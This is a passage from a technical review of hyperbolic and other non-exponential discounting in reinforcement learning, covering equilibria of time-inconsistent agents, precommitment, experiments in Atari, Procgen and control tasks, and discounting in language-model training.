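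With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, the certain move raises the chance of being in B next by 0.5, which is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 times the difference between the exponential values of B and A. Making the move means giving up a reward of 2, so it is worthwhile only if the difference is more than 10. If later selves always make the certain move, the difference is 9.4 and the present self prefers to take the 2. If later selves always take the 2, the difference is 10.7 and the present self prefers the certain move. So neither always making the move nor always taking the 2 is an equilibrium. If the agent chooses between the actions with equal probability, the difference is exactly 10 and no self has a reason to deviate.

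That equilibrium is worth 18.0 from A. The best plan, taking the 2 once and then always making the certain move, is worth 19.0. But an agent that replans at every visit takes the 2 every time and gets less than 17.

*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a stationary equilibrium exists for general discount functions if the agent may randomise. The proof requires a finite number of states, discount weights with a finite sum, and some technical conditions. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) extends the result to infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. An agent that can't randomise may have no equilibrium. *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (2017) gives an example in which the agent decides when to stop. There is exactly one equilibrium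 if the task has a deadline, but there may be none if the task is endless.

There can also be many equilibria, in which case the requirement that no self should deviate does not determine how the agent will act. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites a result by Krusell and Smith that a standard model of economic growth has a continuum of equilibria under quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

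Learning an equilibrium is harder than learning a committed plan, because no known contraction leads to an equilibrium. Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues' algorithm quickly adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values, while slowly correcting the estimates. They prove that if the algorithm converges, its limit is an equilibrium, but they don't prove that it converges.

Cao and Wang study a procedure that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They prove that it converges if discounting is strong enough, and they give an example where it doesn't. An agent receives a penalty of 2 at every step in a bad state and can take an extra penalty of 4 to leave for good. Its discount function is the average of 0.99^t and 0.01^t. If later selves will almost never leave, the discounted future penalty is about 51, so the present self should leave now. But if later selves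 will leave at once, that penalty is only about 3, so the present self should stay and let the next self leave. The procedure switches between these two answers forever, although there is an equilibrium in which the agent leaves with some probability at each step.

Even when an equilibrium exists, finding it may take too much computation. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) treats an agent as a series of selves, one per step, each discounting exponentially with its own discount factor. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists but that computing one is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can always find one in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

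Some special cases are much easier to solve. In *Exploratory Investment-Consumption with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Saunders describes joint work that found exact formulas for an investor's equilibrium policies when satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption. Two learning algorithms for this problem worked in simulations.

### Why the learners' best values cannot be summed

A mixture requires all of its learners to evaluate the same policy. Separate Q-learners don't, because each one computes values as if the agent will later do what is best under that learner's own discount factor.

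Learners with γ below 0.775 compute their values as if the agent will take the 6 at the junction, and the rest as if it will wait for the 10. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first group contributes 0.216 to the average value of the open road on day 0, and the second contributes 1.088. The total is 1.304, which is higher than the open road's value under any policy.

This error can lead to a choice that no consistent reasoning supports. If the closed road led to 10.2 units on day 7 instead of 9, it would be worth 1.275, more than either outcome of the open road. The summed learners would still take the open road and then choose the 6 at the junction.

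Fedus and colleagues combined the values of exponential learners in this way. Moghimi and colleagues call the method theoretically incoherent because the resulting policy restarts its objective at every step and isn't guaranteed to be optimal for any single objective.

One remedy is for every learner to evaluate the policy the agent actually follows. Once the agent has taken the 6 at the junction often enough, the learners' values for the open road average 1.0, so the agent takes the closed road to the 9, as the sophisticated planner does. But learning may not settle, because the discount function in Cao and Wang's failed example is a mixture of two exponentials, which is equivalent to two exponential learners evaluating the same policy.

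The other remedy makes the agent a committed planner. Moghimi and colleagues multiply each learner's weight by γ^t, where t is the time since the start, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Three equally weighted learners with γ = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have weights of 0.853, 0.146 and 0.001 after three steps. This shift toward learners with higher γ cancels the steep first-step discount that would otherwise restart at every state. At the junction, the reweighted average values the reward of 10 at 6.25 and the alternative at 5.0, so the agent keeps to its plan.

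### Discounting as a chance of survival

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derive the committed planner's equation for continuous time. They treat D(t) as the probability that the task is still going after time t. Any such function has a hazard rate h(t), which for the hyperbola is k/(1 + kt). If the state x is a single number, the optimal value satisfies

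h(t)V(x, t) = max over a of [r(x, a) + ∂V/∂t + f(x, a)∂V/∂x + ½g(x, a)²∂²V/∂x²]

Here f is the average speed at which action a moves the state, and g is the size of the random movements around that average. The left side is the rate at which the agent expects to lose value because the task may end. The right side adds the reward to the growth in value from the passage of time, the directed movement and the random movement. With exponential discounting, h is constant, so value doesn't depend on t if rewards and movements don't. Schultheis and colleagues solve the equation by training a neural network until the two sides nearly match at randomly chosen states and times.

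Bayraktar and colleagues object that this method, like those of Fedus and of Alexander and Brown, produces policies that the agent will not stick to, because its later preferences will conflict with them. This is true of an agent that dislikes delay itself and always measures it from the present. But if the discounting reflects a real hazard, an agent that takes account of having survived so far will keep to its plan, as in Sozou's argument. A programmer can also build an agent that measures delay from a fixed starting time, whereas a person may have no such control over their later preferences.

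Schultheis and colleagues say that their agents show preference reversals, but these are the opposite of the usual human ones. In one simulated task, the agent can spend its income for immediate reward or invest it for later interest. It spends at first and invests later, because the expected hazard falls as the task goes on. In another, it first moves to a small nearby reward and later crosses to a larger, more distant one. These agents become more patient over time, as they planned to from the start, whereas a person who gives in to temptation becomes less patient as the reward gets closer.

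Schultheis and colleagues prove that, in an endless task with bounded rewards, discounting by a generalised hyperbola, 1/(1 + bt)^g, gives a finite value if the exponent g is greater than 1. If g is 1 or less and the reward rate always stays above some positive amount, the value is infinite.

For the q-exponential, g = 1/(1 − q), so the discount weights have a finite sum for any q between 0 and 1. The total value of a constant reward of 1 per unit of time is then 1/(qk), which rises from 1/k at q = 1 (exponential discounting) to infinity as q approaches 0. The sum is infinite for the plain hyperbola (q = 0) and for the negative values of q that Takahashi often estimated. The equilibrium proof of Bayraktar and colleagues also requires a finite sum, so it excludes the plain hyperbola. These restrictions don't matter for a single reward or for a task that ends by a fixed time.

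### Recovering a discount function from behaviour

Schultheis and colleagues also infer a person's discount function from their actions. They record the state and time at which the person switches from one action to another. The two actions should be equally good at that moment, so each switch serves as an indifference point in a continuing task. They then search for the discount parameters that make the calculated values of the two actions as close as possible across all the switches.

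In simulations with noise added to the switching times, the mismatch was smallest near the true parameters. According to the appendix to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, the true discount functions were 1/(1 + t)³ for the investment task and 1/(1 + t)⁵ for the other, so the test did not include a plain hyperbola. The method requires knowing the rewards and how actions change the state, and it assumes that the person follows the optimal plan from the start. The researchers had not yet tried it on people.

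That last assumption matters because the same discount function leads to different behaviour in different planners. The sophisticated planner on the two roads gives up a chance of 10 units to get 9 on the same day. An observer who assumed a committed planner could not explain that choice with any discount function. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) therefore considers both naive and sophisticated planners when inferring what people want. In its example, a person takes a route past a doughnut shop without foreseeing that it will tempt her, and stops there. The route is a poor choice whether she prefers doughnuts or the vegetarian café, but naive planning explains why she took it.

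### Risk as well as delay

Moghimi and colleagues extend the committed planner to risk-sensitive agents. Their agent learns the probability distribution of its discounted total reward, not just the average. It also has to keep track of the reward it has already earned, because an agent trying to avoid a very low total can take more risk after a good start.

The agent keeps a "stock" of past rewards, measured in units of reward received now. After each step, it adds the latest reward to the stock and divides the sum by D(t+1)/D(t). With k = 1, a reward of 4 on the first step becomes a stock of 8, because a reward on the next step carries half the weight of one on the first. Adding the future discounted reward to the stock and multiplying the sum by D(t) always gives the total as judged from the start.

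Moghimi and colleagues prove that, in a task with a known last step, working backwards with this extra information finds the optimal policy for any discount function that never rises. The result holds for a wide range of attitudes to risk. The main condition is that an agent that prefers each possible outcome of one lottery to the corresponding outcome of another must also prefer the first lottery.

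A small grid task shows how delay and risk interact. The agent can head for one of six targets, each farther away than the last. The nearest pays 40 or 0 with equal probability, the second 70 or 0, the fourth a certain 20, and the sixth 40 or 30. An agent that cares only about the average goes to the second target under exponential discounting with γ = 0.8, but to the nearest under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. A very risk-averse agent goes to the fourth target under the same exponential discounting, but to the sixth under the hyperbolic. Hyperbolic discounting therefore makes the first agent choose an earlier reward and the second a later one. The second agent goes farther because the hyperbolic discount factor falls by only 33% between the fourth and sixth targets, while the exponential one falls by 59%.

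The guarantee for endless tasks is more limited. The agent follows its true preferences up to a chosen step, then ignores risk and discounts exponentially. For one common measure of risk, the loss is at most bR²W²/8, where b is the degree of risk aversion, R is the range of possible rewards and W is the total weight on rewards after the switch. With b = R = 1 and W = 0.4, the loss is at most 0.02. But the proof assumes that the discount function becomes exponential at the switch, so the bound covers the loss from ignoring risk from then on, but not the loss from replacing the long tail of a hyperbolic discount function with an exponential one.

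In a simulated investment task, the agent could pay 100 for a goal halfway through or 150 for a goal at the end. When the later goal was worth twice as much, agents that discounted hyperbolically were more likely to achieve the early one than agents that discounted exponentially. Moghimi and colleagues interpret this as preference reversal, but two agents that stuck to their plans and differed only in impatience would produce the same result. The gap between hyperbolic and exponential discounting was smaller for risk-averse agents, which tended to secure a goal as soon as they could. In Atari video games, the reweighted mixture outscored the version that restarts its objective in 39 of 50 games.

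### Giving up a choice in advance

Taking the closed road is a form of precommitment, since the agent removes an option that it would otherwise choose later. On day 0, the sophisticated planner would prefer any reward above 8 units on day 7 to the open road, so it would give up almost 2 of the 10 units to avoid the temptation. The offer has to come before day 2, when the 9 and the 6 are both worth 1.5. After that, the agent prefers to keep the choice.

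People precommit in many ways. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, mention Great Depression savings clubs that made members save for Christmas, and gambling machines that stop when players reach a limit they set beforehand. They examined four TD models with hyperbolic discounting, and only their mixture of micro-agents could precommit. The other three discounted hyperbolically only across a single transition or when there were no choices to make.

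They point out that a mixture might precommit without foreseeing its own change of mind. It could learn from experience that the path without the temptation leads to a better result, as judged from the start. Alternatively, different systems in the brain might control the two choices. A deliberate system might choose the path without the temptation, while a faster, more automatic one takes over when a reward is within reach.

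Impulsive agents have the most to gain from precommitment, but they need to commit earlier than others. In a choice between 6 units and 10 units two days later, a hyperbolic discounter with discount rate k switches its preference from the 10 to the 6 when the 6 is 3 − 1/k days away, which is one day for k = 0.5 and 2.9 days for k = 10. An agent with k below 1/3 never prefers the 6, so it doesn't need to precommit. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that treatment for addiction should leave more time between the commitment and the temptation for people who discount steeply.

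Small differences in the tail of the discount curve can matter more than the fitted k. Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared two people whose choices both gave a k of about 1 per day, and calculated whether each would precommit six days before a choice between $100 immediately and $150 a day later. A perfect hyperbola favours precommitment, because six days ahead the $150 is worth $18.75 and the $100 is worth $14.29. On the two people's measured curves, only one of them should precommit.

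It is less clear why people bind themselves. *Conquering the inner couch potato* tested the idea that they do it to make up for weak willpower. In a task with delayed rewards, a model that included willpower explained people's choices no better than a simpler one, and fitted every participant's choices worse once the researchers penalised its extra complexity.

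## Does non-exponential discounting help artificial agents?

Programmers usually judge an artificial agent by its undiscounted return, such as its final score in a game, so hyperbolic discounting is worth using only if it leads to a higher score. In a fair test, the exponential agent must have a well-chosen γ and a network as large as the hyperbolic agent's, but few experiments have met both conditions.

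The case is different when the goal itself involves non-exponential discounting. Ko and Huh, for example, plan consumption for someone whose impatience changes over time. Their method avoids the Bellman recursion but needs a simulator of the environment.

### One network with many outputs

Fedus and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks, to build an agent that acts on hyperbolic values. Kurth-Nelson and Redish had given each micro-agent its own table of values, but a video game has too many possible screens to list in a table. Fedus and colleagues' agent instead passes the screen through a shared network, which reduces it to a set of features. Several small output layers, ten in the Atari experiments, take these features as input. Each uses ordinary Q-learning to estimate the value of every action under its own discount factor. The agent then takes the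 action with the highest weighted sum of these values, which approximates the action's hyperbolic value.

The extra outputs add little training time. Moghimi and colleagues found that their own agent with ten discount factors took less than 5% longer to train than one with a single factor. However, a consistent hyperbolic plan needs a time-dependent policy, which this agent lacks.

### Choosing a risky path

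Fedus and colleagues first tested the method on Pathworld, a task designed so that hyperbolic discounting should help. The agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, so the fourth path takes 16 steps and gives a reward of 4. In each episode the agent faces a constant risk of dying at every step, but the rate is hidden from the agent and drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. The expected reward from path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²), which is the same as discounting the reward hyperbolically with k = 0.05.

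The hyperbolic agent estimated these expected rewards with a mean squared error of 0.002. The best single discount factor had an error of 0.566.

An exponential agent with a single γ could still choose the best path. The fourth and fifth paths tie for the highest expected reward, at 2.22. With γ = 0.975, the agent values them at 2.67 and 2.66, so it takes the fourth. But if it had to choose between the first path and a tenth path of 100 steps, it would wrongly take the first, because it values them at 0.98 and 0.80 when their expected rewards are 0.95 and 1.67. A hyperbola predicts the values of the whole set of paths better, but this affects behaviour only when the available options change.

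That advantage also depends on knowing roughly how hazardous the environment is. When the agent used k = 0.025, half the correct value, its error was 0.814, worse than that of the best single γ. When the hazard rate came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, lower than the 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

### Two changes at once in Atari

Fedus and colleagues ran a harder test on Atari video games. They added the ten outputs to Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent that combines several earlier improvements. The hyperbolic version beat ordinary Rainbow in 14 of 19 games, with three training runs per game.

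Unlike Rainbow, this version learned values for ten discount factors and acted on their weighted sum. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers trained another agent that learned the same ten values but acted only on the one with the largest γ. It did about as well as the hyperbolic agent, so they concluded that the improvement came from learning over several horizons, which serves as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction problem that helps a network learn useful features. Here the shared features have to support predictions of both near and distant rewards.

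On the full set of 60 games, the agent acting on the largest γ scored higher than Rainbow in 39, lower in 18 and the same in three. Some differences were huge. It scored about 65,000 in *Seaquest*, compared with about 11,800 for Rainbow, and about 900 in *Private Eye*, compared with about 21,600. The benefit also depended on the rest of the agent. Rainbow replays transitions more often if their TD errors were large. Using the average error of all ten outputs to set this priority hurt performance in four of ten games.

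Atari was a poor test of hyperbolic discounting. Fedus and colleagues expected hyperbolic discounting to help only when the hazard is unknown and the agent must choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, and Atari games involve little unknown hazard. The paper's settings also removed the hyperbola's long tail. With k = 0.01 and discount factors capped at 0.99, the curve is approximately 0.99^t/(1 + 0.01t) after rescaling it to start at 1.

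| Delay in steps | Hyperbola, k = 0.01 | Exponential, γ = 0.99 | Mixture capped at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The supposedly hyperbolic agent was therefore less patient at every delay than the agent acting on γ = 0.99, whereas a true hyperbola with k = 0.01 would have been more patient. Their similar scores are weak evidence about whether a discount function with a long tail helps.

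### Levels the agent has not seen

Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically, comes closer to the conditions hyperbolic discounting is supposed to suit, where the hazard is unknown. Researchers train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the full range. Episodes vary widely in length, so the agent can't be sure how long it has to collect a reward.

Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2022), in *Hyperbolically Discounted Advantage Estimation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested hyperbolic discounting with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A PPO agent learns a policy directly and uses value estimates to calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The researchers gave the agent five value outputs and combined the five resulting advantages with hyperbolic weights. They report improvements of up to 200% over ordinary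 PPO, or three times its score. However, the ordinary agent had only one value output, so the gains could come from learning values over several horizons rather than from hyperbolic weighting. The researchers left tests of the individual components to later work.

A follow-up, *Policy Optimization using Horizon Regularized Advantage to Improve Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Nafi, Ali and colleagues, 2024), compared hyperbolic weights with a simple average of the five advantages. Both versions beat PPO, so the gain doesn't require hyperbolic weights. It may still come from non-exponential discounting, because an average of several exponentials isn't exponential either. With the discount factors that worked best (0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99), the average weight is 0.96 after one step and 0.11 after 100. A single exponential with a weight of 0.96 after one step would fall to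 about 0.02 after 100.

The follow-up also argues that the auxiliary-task explanation fails for this kind of agent, since its policy is separate from its values. But the policy and the values share most of the network, so the extra value outputs could still improve the features the policy uses.

Ali, Nafi and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in 2022, described in *Efficient Multi-Horizon Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a version of Rainbow on all 16 Procgen games, with five runs per game. One agent learned a single value with γ = 0.99. Two others each learned values for the same five γs, but one chose actions using the value with the largest γ and the other used the hyperbolic sum. Learning several horizons instead of one usually helped or made no difference. The hyperbolic agent did slightly better than the largest-γ agent in most games and in the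 overall statistics, though neither was best in every game.

This is evidence that how the agent acts can matter, as well as what it learns. But the largest γ was again 0.99, so the hyperbolic agent was again less patient. An agent acting on a single intermediate factor, such as 0.95, might have done as well. The researchers tried acting on the smallest factor, about 0.91, which did worse in a first test on four games, but they did not try the factors in between.

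### Ali's thesis

*Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning* (Ali, 2023) concludes from the Procgen results that learning over several horizons is not enough on its own. The completed thesis, *Non-exponential reward discounting in deep reinforcement learning*, adds a second parameter to the hyperbola for sensitivity to delay. It also applies hyperbolic discounting to teams of agents and reports that this could improve cooperation.

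In the 2023 plan for this work, each member of a team draws its own hazard rate at the start of an episode, so some members are short-sighted and others far-sighted. This differs from giving one agent a hyperbolic value, because each member still discounts exponentially within the episode. A fair comparison would include a team whose members all use the same well-chosen γ, and a team whose varied discount factors do not average to a hyperbola.

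### A recursive rule in two control tasks

Kobayashi avoided the problem of extra outputs by using Alexander and Brown's recursive rule, which adjusts a single discount factor as the value changes. The experiment used two standard simulations, with 50 trials for each method. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, gets steady rewards and is punished when it fails. In Acrobot, it swings up a two-jointed arm and is punished steadily until it succeeds, when it gets a reward.

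Kobayashi compared the hyperbolic rule with a constant γ of 0.99 and with a constant γ equal to the average factor the hyperbolic agent had used. The hyperbolic agent did best in CartPole but worse than γ = 0.99 in Acrobot. The constant average did worst in both, which suggests that varying the discount factor helped. But Kobayashi set the hyperbolic agent's parameters by experiment and did not search for the best constant γ. The results are mixed and give no general reason to prefer the hyperbolic rule.

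### Atari with better controls

Moghimi and colleagues ran the most informative Atari comparison since 2019. They tested their reweighted mixture, which keeps to its original plan, against four other agents on 50 games, with three training runs each. Like the agent of Fedus and colleagues, the mixture learns ten discount factors.

| Comparison agent | Receives the time step | Games in which the reweighted agent did better | Its median advantage |
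|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, restarting at every step | No | 39 | 18.1% |
| Hyperbolic, restarting at every step | Yes | 33 | 8.0% |
| Ten factors, acting on the largest | No | 36 | 17.0% |
| One factor, γ = 0.99 | No | 40 | 51.3% |

The reweighted agent receives the time step as an input. When the researchers gave the restarting agent this input too, the reweighted agent's median advantage fell by more than half. The rest of the advantage must come from the weights, but not necessarily from time consistency. With the researchers' k of 0.05, the first step of delay leaves 95% of a reward's value, and the 101st leaves 99.2% of what remained. The restarting agent applies the steep first-step discount throughout the game. The reweighted agent soon becomes much more patient, and that alone could explain its higher scores.

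The agent that acts on the largest factor is patient from the start and still did worse, but it did not receive the time step. The comparison lacks a control version of this agent that receives it. The single-factor agent is a weaker comparison, because its γ was 0.99 while the other agents' factors went up to almost 0.999. All the scores came from clipped rewards, which count a large gain in points the same as a small one, so they are not the games' actual scores.

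### Learning which horizon to use

An agent can learn the weights instead of having them fixed in advance. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) used ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, with a separate value table for each. A small network assigns the weights, which can differ between states. It adjusts them to reduce the undiscounted TD error of the combined value, since the aim is to maximise undiscounted return.

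They tested this agent on three grid tasks, switching tasks every 4,000 episodes. In the first, the agent collected 40 scattered items, and a γ of about 0.94 to 0.97 worked best. In the second, it had to reach a distant goal while avoiding lava. The third had eight small rewards worth 4 in total and a jackpot of 36 that disappeared after 2,116 steps, and the best γ was about 0.99. Therefore, no single fixed γ was best for all three tasks.

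Across ten runs, the adaptive agent's return stayed between 36 and 40 out of a possible 40, comparable to the return from the best single discount factor for each task. The agent always learned to reach the jackpot but did not reliably collect the small rewards. In five runs, the network favoured discount factors that were not the best for that task. The researchers reset the exploration and learning rates at each switch and chose the learning rates for each task, so the agent did not adapt entirely on its own.

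The benefit here comes from not having to tune γ, rather than from discounting along a particular curve. Samiei and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, all the weight moves to the single best discount factor, which would make the discounting exponential again. One assumption is that the best factor also gives the smallest undiscounted error. But a fully trained learner with γ = 1 has zero undiscounted error on average, so the network should eventually select γ = 1 even where a smaller γ performs better. In the experiments it usually selected smaller factors, perhaps because the γ = 1 values were still inaccurate.

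### Language models

Most reinforcement learning for language models doesn't discount rewards. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. A model often gets a single reward at the end, such as for a correct answer, so the total reward is finite without discounting. With γ below 1, a correct answer would be worth less if it took more tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time).

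*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used this effect to shorten answers to mathematics problems. Averaged over repeated training runs, models trained with discounting were as accurate as those trained without it but gave shorter answers. The discounting was exponential, with a single γ.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gave each type of reward its own discount factor. A low γ worked better for penalising repetition, because it tied the penalty to the tokens that caused it, while a high γ worked better for rewarding correct answers. When the researchers lowered the γ for correctness, the model more quickly abandoned approaches that did not soon lead to an answer. Each type of reward was still discounted exponentially.

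A hyperbolic discount would penalise extra tokens proportionally less as an answer gets longer. With an exponential discount of γ = 0.999 per token, another 1,000 tokens always remove 63% of the reward's remaining value. With a hyperbolic discount of k = 0.001, the first 1,000 tokens remove 50%, but going from 10,000 to 11,000 removes only 8%. The hyperbolic discount might discourage padding in short answers without penalising long reasoning so heavily, but a fair test would have to compare it with a well-tuned γ and with a direct penalty on length.
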